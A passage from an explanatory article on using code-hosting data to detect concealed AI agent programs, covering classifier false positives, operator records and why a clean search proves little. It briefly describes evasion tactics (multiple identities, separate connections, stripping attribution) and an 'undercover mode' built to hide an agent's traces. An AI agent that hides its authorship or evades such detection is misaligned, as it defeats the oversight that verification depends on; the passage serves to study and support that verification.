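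Public traces could still contribute to such a system. According to the paper, an attempt to evade a weak check may expose the cheat to a stronger one. In its example, a country that builds a data centre under water to hide it from satellites has to hire one of the few companies with the right experience, whose staff might reveal the project. On a code host, an operator avoiding detection might have to create many identities, pay for separate connections and instruct staff to remove attribution. Each step leaves records with a host, a supplier or an employee. The undercover mode is a small example, because the code written to hide the agent's traces leaked.

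### A lead for inquiry

Code-hosting data is therefore most useful for deciding whom to ask. A cluster of linked accounts, an unreleased model's name or a confession in a comment would be a good reason to question an organisation, or to ask a hosting platform to check its records. This evidence doesn't need to be conclusive, as long as the inquiry that follows would do little harm to an innocent developer.

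A classifier's score on a single contribution is too weak even for that. In the example with ordinary agent use, 187,995 of the 188,445 flagged pull requests had nothing to do with the program. An investigator who contacted everyone on the list would mostly bother people who had used a legal product without mentioning it, and some who had used no AI at all. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that scores can help reviewers choose which commits to examine, but that only disclosure shows which ones an agent wrote.

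Proof would have to come from records that show who ran the agents and with what instructions, or from someone who was involved. In all four incidents with a confirmed operator, the operator's own records were part of the evidence. Those operators cooperated, but an organisation that had lied about its agents might delete its logs, so the host's records and staff testimony would matter more.

A search that finds nothing is even weaker evidence. If a thorough search would find one in 20 concealed programs, which may be an overestimate, and never raise a false alarm, someone who initially put the chance that an organisation was running a program at 50% would still put it at 49% after a clean search. A government could not use a clean search of GitHub to certify that a developer had kept a promise to build no autonomous agents.
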